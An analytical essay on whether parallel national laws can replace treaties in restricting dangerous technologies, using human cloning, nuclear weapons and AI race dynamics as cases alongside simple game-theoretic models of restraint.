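# Can national regulation replace a treaty in restricting dangerous technologies?

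## What would it mean for national rules to replace a treaty?

States restrict dangerous technologies in two main ways. They can make a treaty, in which they promise each other to refrain, or each can pass its own law without promising other states anything. The result is only loosely connected to the legal form. In 2005, after four years of argument, the members of the United Nations gave up on a binding treaty against human cloning and settled for a text with no legal force, according to the Associated Press's *U.N. Divided* (2005). Many states banned cloning anyway, about 46 of them according to an undated tally, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. Nobody has yet produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby. Nearly every state belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet nine states have nuclear weapons.

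The contrast between human cloning and nuclear weapons shows that countries can hold back from a technology without a treaty, and can pursue one despite a treaty. It does not show that treaties are useless. Governments have a military reason to build nuclear weapons but none to clone people, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine when it would otherwise have risen much higher.

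### The legal forms

*Unilateral regulation* is a restriction that one state adopts under its own law or policy, without a binding promise from other states. The United States did this in 2014, when it stopped funding certain experiments that can make viruses more dangerous.

*Parallel national regulation* exists when many states separately adopt similar restrictions and no treaty obliges them to keep them. These restrictions can still differ considerably. In *Variations and voids*, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) compared the rules on cloned embryos in thirty countries and reported that no two regulated cloning identically. Seven had no legislation on it, but Pattinson and Caulfield warn against reading that as an absence of regulation, since governments can regulate without statutes. A survey of 106 countries, summarised in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal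 restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021), found that 96 had policy documents relevant to editing human embryos, eggs or sperm. Those documents range from legislation to guidelines and codes, so the figure of 96 mixes binding law with professional advice.

A *treaty* is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that have consented to it. This definition follows the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A document titled a convention, protocol or charter can also be a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, that depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties.

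In a *non-binding declaration*, states announce an aim but deliberately take on no legal duty. The 2005 cloning text is an example. According to the United Nations record, the British delegate said during the debate that the declaration would not affect his country's support for stem cell research.

A state can also bind itself through a public declaration, which falls somewhere between a national rule and a treaty. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that a public declaration showing a will to be bound may create a legal obligation, and that the state cannot then revoke it arbitrarily. Its examples include France's 1974 statements about ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A state acting alone can therefore do anything from adjusting a funding policy, which it may reverse next year, to making a promise that other states are entitled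 to rely on.

A treaty comes to bind a state in steps. A state that signs a treaty usually signals that it intends to proceed, and it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it is not yet bound by the terms. It consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, often after its parliament has approved. The treaty begins to bind the states that have consented when it enters into force, typically once a fixed number of them have done so. A state can lawfully withdraw under the treaty's exit clause or with the consent of all the parties. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* gives a fallback rule for treaties with no exit clause, under which the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow exit or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

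Any of these forms can impose either a *pause* or a permanent ban. A pause, also called a moratorium, is a halt that states intend to lift on a set date, when a condition is met, or by a later decision. The American funding halt of 2014 was a pause, and it ended in 2017. A permanent ban is harder to sustain because every future government has to keep it, but only a pause raises the question of who will be ahead when it ends.

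National law and treaties also overlap. A treaty binds states, but the people who run laboratories and enrichment plants answer to national law, so governments pass legislation to give the treaty effect at home. This is one reason ratification takes time. A working treaty is therefore, in most cases, national regulation plus a promise between governments, and whether national rules can replace it depends on how much that promise adds.

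### Legal form and coverage

The legal form of a restriction doesn't determine how many capable states it covers, though people often confuse the two. Some states may continue using a technology despite a treaty, and every capable state may have stopped even where there are only national laws. The table sorts some cases by legal form and coverage.

| | Covers nearly all the states able to do it | Leaves out capable states that matter |
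|---|---|---|
| **Treaty in force** | Chemical weapons; the spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Possession of nuclear weapons by the nine states that have them; the Council of Europe's 1998 protocol against cloning, taken alone |
| **No treaty in force** | Human reproductive cloning worldwide; underground nuclear tests in recent decades | The American funding pause on dangerous virus experiments; limits on advanced AI |

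Some of these placements are debatable. Nuclear weapons appear twice because coverage depends on which harm is meant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nearly every state that might newly acquire nuclear weapons, so it addresses the harm of their spread, but if the harm is that the weapons exist at all, it misses the states that have them. Cloning appears twice because the Council of Europe's protocol is a treaty that prohibits it, but the protocol is regional, and most of the world's restraint on cloning comes from national rules outside it.

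Coverage also matters mainly among states capable of carrying out the procedure. The Center for Genetics and Society presents it as a shortfall that its 46 countries are less than a quarter of the world's total, but whether it is one depends on which countries are missing. A state with no laboratory that could attempt the procedure adds little by banning it, at least for now, while a single well-equipped country without a ban could defeat the purpose of the other 46 bans.

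### Four tests

To be effective, a restriction of any legal form must reach every state able to do the harm (coverage), last when governments change (durability), let other states see whether it is being followed (visibility), and take effect before the harm occurs (speed). National rules replace a treaty if they do these things about as well as the treaty that states could realistically have agreed on. Comparing them with an ideal treaty, signed by everyone and perfectly inspected, would be unfair because real treaties also fall short on all four criteria.

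Wilson and Baum (2013) argue in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* that because people can develop bioengineering, nanotechnology or AI anywhere in the world, a treaty could be the most effective way to make that development safe. The premise is sound and supports wide coverage, but a treaty provides that only if the states concerned agree to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Neither a treaty nor a set of matching national laws binds a *holdout*, meaning a capable state that stays outside the restriction.

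States can leave treaties, although treaties look more durable than national rules because a parliament can repeal its own statute and a minister can often cancel a policy even more easily. For example, a state can leave the Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights agreement, three months after giving written notice. The *Treaty Handbook* records that one state has invoked that clause. Where the head of government can give such notice alone, a criminal statute that needs a parliamentary majority to repeal may well be harder to undo than the treaty. The stronger kind of unilateral declaration is also somewhat durable. To judge whether a state has revoked one arbitrarily, the International Law Commission would consider how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

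A treaty can add most to national rules by making countries' activities more visible, because it can give outsiders a right to inspect them. The *Treaty Handbook* notes that many disarmament treaties impose monitoring and reporting requirements. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, however, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing it. Matching national laws give foreigners no right of inspection, but some activities can be detected without one. Seismometers, for example, pick up sizeable underground nuclear explosions.

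The usual complaint against treaties is that they are slow, and the record supports it. Kühn (2019), in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, estimates that states took almost a quarter of a century to devise global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier states limit exports of missile technology, came almost fifty years after the first long-range rockets. That regime is informal, which suggests that the delay did not come from making rules binding. Kühn adds that the superpowers arguably had to come to the brink of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis before they could agree on rules. Wilson and Baum describe a general "treaty fatigue", in which some poorer countries lack the resources to administer more agreements and some richer ones are unwilling to pay for them. They list an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe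 among the things that might overcome it.

Treaties also trade off speed against coverage. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only after every state on an attached list has ratified it. That rule guarantees coverage of the states that matter, but it is also why the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. *The global governance of human cloning* dates the cloning of Dolly the sheep to July 1996, and the Council of Europe had its protocol against human cloning ready in 1998. Two years is very quick for a treaty, but this one was only among European states.

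How much each of the four tests matters varies from case to case. A rule that covers three quarters of the capable states prevents much of the harm when harm accumulates, but it may do little to protect anyone when a single failure could be a catastrophe for everyone.

### What would have happened without the rule

Even if a restriction passes all four tests and nobody uses the technology, the restriction may not be the reason. Some technologies go unused because they are difficult, expensive or unwanted. The United States dropped its plans for nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost and risk. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over an enemy, although an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. The three countries may have given them up because they were poor weapons rather than out of self-restraint.

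Cloning has the same difficulty. India's delegate told the General Assembly in 2005 that his country opposed reproductive cloning because of doubts about its safety, success and utility, as well as its ethics. A government that suspects a procedure will not work gives up very little by banning it. Some evidence does point to demand for cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society describes advocates who hoped to produce a clone before a global ban arrived, expecting opposition to weaken once a clone existed.

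Abstention is evidence that a rule works only to the extent that some state would otherwise have used the technology. Suppose that *n* states could use it and that each, without a rule, has an independent probability *p* of doing so within a decade. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a rule completely restrains *k* of them, the chance rises to (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Take an invented example with twenty capable states and a rule that restrains eighteen. If *p* is 10%, the chance that no state uses the technology is about 12% without the rule and 81% with it. Abstention by all twenty is then nearly seven times as likely if the rule works as if it does nothing, so it is decent evidence that the rule works. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is 98% without the rule and 99.8% with it, so abstention is almost no evidence that the rule works. Real states are not independent, since one state's use may tempt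 or frighten others into following, but the point still holds.

The better evidence comes from states that had the means to proceed and visibly wanted to, stopped when a rule took effect, and perhaps started again when it lapsed. *Leakage*, the movement of a restricted activity to places that still allow it, shows that a rule has force at home but that its coverage is too narrow. The historical record is also biased. Weapons built in defiance of a ban are famous, while projects that officials shelved at the planning stage often left few papers, so a list of known cases probably understates how often states have held back.

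The question matters now because of a dispute over advanced AI. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt work on the most capable systems until developers can show that people will be able to keep them under control. A common reply is that only a treaty would help, because a country that stops alone lets less scrupulous rivals take the lead, and that states will never agree to a treaty on a technology so useful and so hard to monitor. Together, these two claims would rule out any pause, but neither is obviously true. The first depends on how many states could continue without the one that stopped, and how fast. The second depends on whether those states would prefer to stop too if the others did.

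## When is it in a state's interest to abstain alone?

Whether a state would give up a dangerous technology without a promise from its rivals depends on what it gains from the technology, whom the technology harms, and how much the state would lose if its rivals kept it.

### A model with two states

In a simple model, two identical states each choose whether to abstain from a technology or develop it. If both abstain, each gets 0. A state that develops alone makes a private gain *g*, but the technology does harm *h* to both states. The state that abstains also suffers a disadvantage *d* from being left behind. If both develop, each makes a gain *k* and suffers an extra harm *e*, because states that are racing take less care.

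| Payoff to one state | The other abstains | The other develops |
|---|---|---|
| It abstains | 0 | −*h* − *d* |
| It develops | *g* − *h* | *k* − *h* − *e* |

If the other state abstains, abstaining is better when *h* is larger than *g*. If the other state develops the technology, abstaining is better only when *e*, the extra harm that a second developer adds, is larger than *k* + *d*. The harm *h* doesn't affect the second comparison because the state suffers it either way. So the harm the technology would do in a rival's hands, however great, is no reason for a state to stop alone.

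Suppose that *g* = 10, *h* = 20, *d* = 10, *k* = 5 and *e* = 5. If the other state abstains, developing yields 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than the 0 from abstaining. If the other state develops, abstaining yields −20 − 10 = −30 and developing yields 5 − 20 − 5 = −20, so developing is better. This is an *assurance game*, in which each state prefers to match the other's choice. Both abstaining and both developing are stable outcomes, because neither state can do better by switching alone.

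Abstaining is in a state's interest only if it is confident enough that the other will abstain too. If the other abstains with probability *q*, abstaining yields −30(1 − *q*) on average and developing yields −10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), so abstaining is better when *q* is above one half. If *d* is 30 instead of 10, *q* has to be above three quarters. Two governments can therefore agree that a technology is dangerous and still both build it, because neither trusts the other enough. A treaty could create that trust, but one state may be able to create it alone by abstaining first. If the other can see this and expects it to last, it will abstain too, because abstaining yields 0 and developing yields −10.

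If *h* is 5 and the other numbers stay the same, each state does better by developing, whatever the other does. If the other state abstains, developing yields 10 − 5 = 5, while abstaining yields 0. If the other state develops, developing yields 5 − 5 − 5 = −5, while abstaining yields −5 − 10 = −15. Both states therefore develop and get −5, although both would have got 0 by abstaining, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Abstaining first does not help, because the other state would still develop, getting 5 and leaving the abstainer with −15. Inspection alone does not help either, because a state that is certain the other is abstaining still does better by developing.

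States can escape the dilemma only by penalizing development. With a penalty slightly above 5, each state prefers to abstain if the other does, which makes the choice an assurance game. With a penalty above 10, each state prefers to abstain whatever the other does. If the states face the same choice every year, the threat of retaliation can serve as the penalty. A state that stops abstaining gains 5 once and then loses 5 in every later year, so it does better to keep abstaining if it values next year at more than half as much as this one. Retaliation works for tariffs, but much less well for a technology that might decide the contest, or cause a catastrophe, the first time a state succeeds with it.

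In both of these games the harm crosses borders. If it instead falls only on the developer's own citizens, with a gain of 1, a harm of 5 and no disadvantage in being left behind, developing yields 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining yields 0, whatever the other state does. A government that cares about its citizens will then ban the technology without a promise from other states.

| | Abstain, other abstains | Develop, other abstains | Abstain, other develops | Develop, other develops |
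|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 0 | −10 | −30 | −20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 5 | −15 | −5 |
| Harm only at home | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

If a technology harms only the state that develops it, national law is enough. In an assurance game, a treaty must give each state confidence that the other is abstaining, and in a prisoner's dilemma it must also provide for punishing states that develop the technology. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes a school of political scientists who hold that issues such as trade, arms control and the environment may differ in these ways, and that the differences strongly affect whether states can cooperate.

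The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma above differ only in the size of *h*, so beliefs about the danger matter a great deal. Say one government puts the harm at 20 and its rival puts it at 5. The rival will develop whatever the first does. The more worried government would have liked to abstain, but it now expects −20 if it develops and −30 if it abstains alone, so it develops too. Here, evidence that persuades the rival of the danger could be as effective as a penalty.

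### How restraint adds up

With more than two states, it also matters how their separate efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett organised his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around this idea. The book is about *global public goods*, which benefit every country once they exist, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a talk by Barrett, covers four examples. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, which makes this a "single best effort". Slowing climate change depends on the total of many countries' efforts. Polio eradication is a "weakest link" good because it fails if the virus survives in a single country. Coordinating international time mainly requires states to agree on one standard.

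Barrett treats mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do", as a separate kind of good. The effect of one state failing to refrain depends on the technology. Each nuclear test in the atmosphere adds some fallout, so a state that stops testing reduces the harm even if others continue. With a pathogen that could start a pandemic, safety depends largely on the least careful laboratory, as with a weakest-link good.

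Weakest-link restraint is fragile, but it can also be easier to agree on than it looks. As in the assurance game, if every other state is abstaining, the last one knows that its own choice decides the outcome, and it will abstain if it fears the harm more than it wants the gain. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on Barrett's later work draw a similar distinction between enforcing cooperation, which states generally struggle to do, and coordinating, which they find relatively easy. The difficulty arises when a state wants the gain more than it fears the harm, because the others' restraint then makes developing the technology more attractive to it.

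Barrett also applies his framework to human cloning. According to Anomaly's (2009) review of *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett argues that a global ban on reproductive cloning would benefit most people because most people oppose it, and he extends the argument to cloning for medical research and to genetic enhancement. Anomaly objects that few people may have an informed opinion on those, and that Barrett relies on pessimistic medical forecasts that new technology could overturn. Anomaly thinks a public good has to be something people actually want, regardless of what a moral theory says they ought to want.

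The objection is strong against the extension to research and enhancement, but weaker against the claim about reproductive cloning, which so many governments have condemned. Even for reproductive cloning, though, offense at a clone born abroad is a slight harm compared with fallout or a pandemic, so in the model cloning stays close to the case where the harm falls only at home. A small harm from cloning abroad gives a government some reason to want a worldwide treaty, but no reason to delay its own ban until there is one.

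### Why the number of states matters

The more states that can use a technology, the more likely it is that one of them will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when every actor means well. In their model, each of *n* actors wants to go ahead with a project only if it is good for the world. Nobody knows the project's true value, so each actor estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5%, that chance is 5% for one actor, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

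The most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high even when the average is about right. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the project's true value is −1 and the errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

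Parallel national regulation doesn't remove this problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that where there is no relevant international law, deferring to national laws recreates the curse between nations, because the nation most optimistic about the project is the most likely to allow it. The curse also makes the assurance game harder. Suppose that a single developer anywhere is enough to cause the harm and the disadvantage, and that each other state has an independent 95% chance of abstaining. A state with one rival can be 95% sure that nobody else will develop the technology. With fourteen rivals, it can be only 49% sure, just below the 50% it needed in the example above. It would then develop the technology too, even though each rival will very probably abstain.

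States could in principle correct for the curse without a treaty. An actor who knows that others could also go ahead should ask what the project is worth if everyone else has judged it a mistake. In one version of the model, the best rule is to act only if the project's estimated value is above 0.54 when there are two actors, and above 1 when there are four. A careful government would therefore regulate more strictly as more countries gain the capability. Many governments seem unlikely to do this, partly because they would have to distrust their own experts, and partly because the model assumes that they all pursue the common good. Scientists have occasionally managed something simpler. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. Their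 moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Some treaties, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, take effect only if every state on a list ratifies them. This can create the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because one state's mistaken refusal blocks the treaty. If ten states are listed and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a worthwhile treaty has about a 40% chance of being blocked.

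All of these figures assume that states err independently, so they are probably too high for governments that read the same scientific reports and watch each other's decisions. If their errors were perfectly correlated, ten states would be no more dangerous than one. Counting the actors is also difficult. A survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AI with general human-level abilities in 2020, but *n* should include only those that could build such AI.

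*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection to their own argument. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. Both replies are plausible, but neither settles the question. But for technologies that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the good results of past mavericks are weak evidence for acting alone, because nobody could learn from the failure and try again.

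### Can one state's restraint weaken the others'?

The analysis so far has assumed that each state takes the others' behaviour as given. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) examined what happens when states react to one another, using pollution as the example, and reached discouraging conclusions.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) models two countries that each choose how much to cut their emissions. Both benefit from the total cut, but each extra unit brings less benefit than the one before, and each country's own cuts become steadily more expensive. Suppose one country cuts more than its narrow self-interest would justify, perhaps to set a good example. The other now has cleaner air, so further cuts are worth less to it and it reduces its own effort. If the benefit of extra cuts falls as fast as their cost rises, the second country cancels half of what the first adds, so ten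 additional units of cuts raise the total by only five.

Cutting emissions alone can turn out worse when countries are about to negotiate. A country already committed to cutting has less to offer in exchange for concessions, because the others expect it to cut anyway. In Hoel's analysis, total emissions can then end up higher than if the country had not acted alone.

With pollution, one country's restraint often makes another's less valuable, but this may not be true of some dangerous technologies. In the assurance game, states develop a technology because they fear being left behind, so a rival's visible restraint gives them less reason to develop it. Patell and Guest (2026) make a related argument about powerful AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If adversaries came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, they might take extreme preventive action, and the United States could lower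 that risk by demonstrating that it would not use AI to threaten them in this way. Patell and Guest propose restraint in using the technology, which is easier to combine with continued development than a pause would be, but harder for outsiders to confirm.

Brandt gives another reason to act alone, which applies even to pollution. Suppose that cutting emissions costs about the same everywhere, and that one country privately discovers it is cheap. If it merely announced this, other governments would suspect it of trying to get them to make the cuts. If it makes large cuts itself, they can infer that the cost is low, and they may cut more too. A country that gives up a technology and prospers could similarly show others that the cost of doing so is low. However, the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from the others, so it will often be disappointed.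 Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

### Why broad treaties tend to ask for little

Acting alone often fails in a prisoner's dilemma, but a treaty can be only a limited remedy. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it, so membership has to be in each state's own interest. Barrett worked out how severe that limitation is in a series of models from the early 1990s, one of which appears in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization.

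The model assumes identical countries that share an environmental resource. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximise their joint benefit, while each outsider maximises its own, and any country may join or leave. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In FAO's example there are ten countries, each of which earns 3,800 without a treaty. If three sign, each member earns 4,600, while the seven outsiders earn 6,200 each because they benefit from the members' cuts without cutting as much themselves. A fourth member would earn only 5,600, so nobody else joins. The treaty raises the total from 38,000 to 57,200. All ten countries acting together would earn 200,000, so the treaty captures about 12% of the possible gain.

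The treaty stays small because the punishment for leaving is weak. When a member leaves, the others cut somewhat less because they have one fewer country to take into account. They have no reason to punish it more harshly, because doing so would hurt themselves.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that for some problems a self-enforcing treaty cannot sustain even three members, while for others it can include 200 countries. An invented example shows why large treaties tend to achieve little. Suppose that restraint costs a country 1 and gives every country a benefit of 0.4. Two countries acting together would get 0.8 each for a cost of 1, so restraint isn't worthwhile for them. Three get 1.2 each, and none of them will leave, because the other two would then give up. A fourth country stays out, since the three will carry on without it. If there are 200 countries,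 each member of this treaty gains 0.2, although universal restraint would have given every country 79. In this model, full membership is stable only when the benefit is so small that restraint isn't worthwhile unless all 200 countries take part. With a benefit of 0.00501, for example, a treaty among all 200 is stable, but each country gains only 0.002 from it.

This result is a serious warning about treaties on dangerous technologies, but Barrett (1999) restricts his analysis to problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a state gains nothing by developing the technology while everyone else abstains, so it has no incentive to free-ride. A treaty may also need to hold only among capable states, perhaps five rather than 200. The result depends on the assumed costs and benefits too. FAO reports that the stable number of members ranges from none to all countries across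 versions of the model, and notes that a different model could allow harsher punishments. Members can also add their own penalties, such as the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### What happens when one side slows down

In the two-state model, the extra harm from racing, *e*, was fixed, but in a real race it depends on how hard each side pushes. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to build very capable AI without regard for safety than to build it safely, so a race would leave less time and money for safety research. They cite a model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman on the danger that competition will lead programmers to loosen restraints.

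If *e* is large enough, a state should stop even though its rival carries on. In the assurance example, raising *e* from 5 to 20 makes developing alongside the rival worth −35, compared with −30 for abstaining. To abstain alone, a government would have to believe that its own participation makes disaster much more likely, and that the added risk outweighs both its gain from taking part and the disadvantage of being left behind. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

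When a state slows down without stopping, its rival may slow down or speed up, depending on the rival's motive. If the rival is hurrying because it fears being left behind, it can ease off a little, and *e* falls for both. If it wants to win, it may hurry more, because a slower leader is easier to catch. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing the United States to AI far beyond human abilities, and they worry that American talk of a race could drive China to start one. Their evidence is mainly about what China says and does in public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme, but it counts against the assumption that China would race no matter what.

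Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely and then use part of its lead to slow down and make its systems safe. How long a leader can slow down without falling behind depends on the size of its lead and how fast its followers move. A drawback of the plan is that, in the model, a larger American lead means a larger *d* for China and so a stronger reason to race. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not go to war to stop the United States from gaining such a lead.

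## Have national laws been enough for human cloning and heritable genome editing?

Cloning a person or editing the genes of a future child mostly affects people in the country where it happens, so a government that disapproves has reason to ban it whatever other governments do, and dozens have. Nobody has shown that the bans on cloning failed. The rules on gene editing failed once, in China in 2018, and companies have since looked for countries where they could try it legally.

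### Why the cloning treaty failed

Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, seven months after her birth. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult ewe's cell and had a surrogate mother carry the embryo. This technique, *somatic cell nuclear transfer*, produced one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

A human embryo made this way could serve two purposes. In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor would place it in a woman's uterus to produce a child. In *research cloning*, also known as therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. They hope to use the cells to grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject.

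International bodies quickly condemned reproductive cloning. UNESCO declared against it in 1997, the World Health Organization passed resolutions in 1997 and 1998, and the Council of Europe completed a protocol against it in 1998. According to *The global governance of human cloning*, none of this amounted to a worldwide ban. UNESCO's declaration had no legal force, and even by 2016 only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified the protocol. France and Germany had sought a worldwide ban in 2001, when they asked the United Nations to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning.

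Almost every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate told the General Assembly in 2005 that there was still unanimity on this, according to the United Nations record. But some states, with Costa Rica and the United States prominent among them, wanted to ban research cloning too, because they feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of it. People who believe that human life begins at fertilisation may find research cloning the worse of the two, since it creates an embryo in order to destroy it. Britain, Belgium, China and others could not accept a total ban because they wanted to keep research cloning available.

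The two groups therefore disagreed about which treaty would be worse than none. The first group preferred a total ban to no treaty, and at least some of its members preferred no treaty to a narrow ban. The second group preferred a narrow ban to no treaty, and no treaty to a total ban. Both groups wanted to stop cloned births, but either treaty would have driven one of them away. National laws avoid this problem because each country can ban cloned births and decide for itself whether to allow cloning for research.

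In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put off work on a human cloning treaty for two years. Iran proposed the delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and Belgium and India supported it. A year later the committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration, which the Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks governments to ban all forms of human cloning to the extent that they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments can interpret this as either including or excluding research cloning, and Thailand's delegate said that states should use their own interpretation.

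The 34 opponents included Britain, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. Many of the countries with the laboratories best able to clone a person would probably have stayed out of a treaty based on the majority's preferred text. But these countries did not object to restricting cloned births. China's delegate said his government would continue to oppose reproductive cloning and strictly control research cloning. Norway's law already prohibited both, but it voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus. The failure to agree on a treaty is therefore poor evidence that governments were unwilling to restrict cloning.

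### The national bans and their gaps

The best available figure for national bans on human cloning is about 50 countries, but it is old and probably too low now. China, for instance, made implanting cloned embryos a specific crime in 2020. Brendan Tobin, a lawyer who co-wrote a United Nations University report on cloning, put the figure at more than 50 in 2007, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*, on the same report, gives about 50 United Nations members with laws against cloning and another 140 without. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns for tighter rules on reproductive technology, lists 46 in an undated tally.

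The United States, which has the world's largest biotechnology industry, has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but neither got through the Senate, where members split over research cloning much as the United Nations had. The country has relied instead on bans in several states, beginning with California in 1997, and on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and maintains that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission. Some members of Congress have doubted that the FDA has this power.

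Existing bans also have gaps. Most refer specifically to somatic cell nuclear transfer, according to *The global governance of human cloning*, so they may not cover newer cloning methods. Some cover the procedure but not its result. In January 2003, when a company claimed that a Dutch woman had given birth to a clone, a Dutch health official said that the Netherlands banned cloning but not the birth of a clone. A woman could therefore have the procedure abroad and give birth at home without breaking the law.

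These gaps worried researchers at the United Nations University (2007), who urged states to outlaw reproductive cloning quickly or prepare to protect clones from abuse and discrimination. They thought the most politically achievable option was a binding worldwide ban that let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. Tobin told the news agency IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and would probably "soon be sharing the planet with us". Nineteen years later there is no treaty, and nobody has produced a human clone. This is strong evidence against the view that the world urgently needed a treaty in 2007, though it doesn't prove that one would have been useless.

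UNESCO asked a working group the same question in 2008. The group recommended a treaty that year, called one premature in 2009, and in 2010 recommended a treaty or a moratorium. Most of the resistance came from governments. When Germany and Brazil preferred to keep the existing rules in 2010, a member of UNESCO's committee of independent experts asked why they now considered a treaty premature, having considered one timely in 2001. By 2011 the experts disagreed among themselves too, and UNESCO dropped the idea. In 2015 its experts again recommended a binding ban. This time the committee of governments called their recommendations "pertinent and timely", but UNESCO did not start drafting one.

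The working group's best argument was that a treaty would give parliaments in poorer countries without cloning laws a text to copy and a reason to act. In 2015 the governments' committee also asked UNESCO staff to collect existing laws and examples of good practice, and *The global governance of human cloning* suggests that sharing these might work as well as a treaty. A country that wants to ban cloning but lacks the expertise to write the law needs help with drafting more than a promise from other countries.

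### The people who said they had cloned a baby

A few groups tried to get around national rules. The best known was Clonaid, a company registered in the Bahamas and linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that sees cloning as a step towards immortality. In 2001 FDA investigators inspected its laboratory, a rented room in a former high school in Nitro, West Virginia. The equipment was modern, but the research notes described little more than a graduate student's work on cow eggs from a slaughterhouse. The laboratory's backer, a former state legislator who wanted to clone his dead baby son, agreed not to attempt it in the United States. By November Clonaid's laboratory was reportedly abroad.

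On 27 December 2002 Clonaid's chief executive, Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve somewhere outside the United States. She presented no mother, child or DNA sample. Clonaid agreed to let a former television science editor choose experts to test the girl, but withdrew after a Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian for her. Boisselier testified that the child was in Israel. By February 2003 the company claimed to have produced five cloned babies, but it has never proved that any of them existed.

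Two fertility doctors made similar claims. Severino Antinori, an Italian, announced cloned pregnancies in 2002 but never provided evidence of them. Panayiotis Zavos, an American, said in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos into four women at a secret location, and that none had a lasting pregnancy.

That these groups moved abroad is evidence that the rules had some force, because the FDA's intervention pushed Clonaid out of the United States. But even outside the rules' reach, the groups had no clone to show. If the law had been the main obstacle, someone with money and skill should have succeeded in one of the 140 countries without a ban.

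### Why nobody has cloned a person

The most obvious alternative explanation is that cloning primates is extremely hard. Scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the Dolly method in 2018. Using cells from a monkey fetus, they implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got six pregnancies and two healthy babies. Using cells from adult monkeys, they implanted embryos in 42 surrogates and got 22 pregnancies but only two live births, and both babies soon died. The results with adult cells are the better guide to copying a living person. At the same success rate in humans, a doctor would need dozens of women, about twenty of them would lose a pregnancy, and no child would survive.

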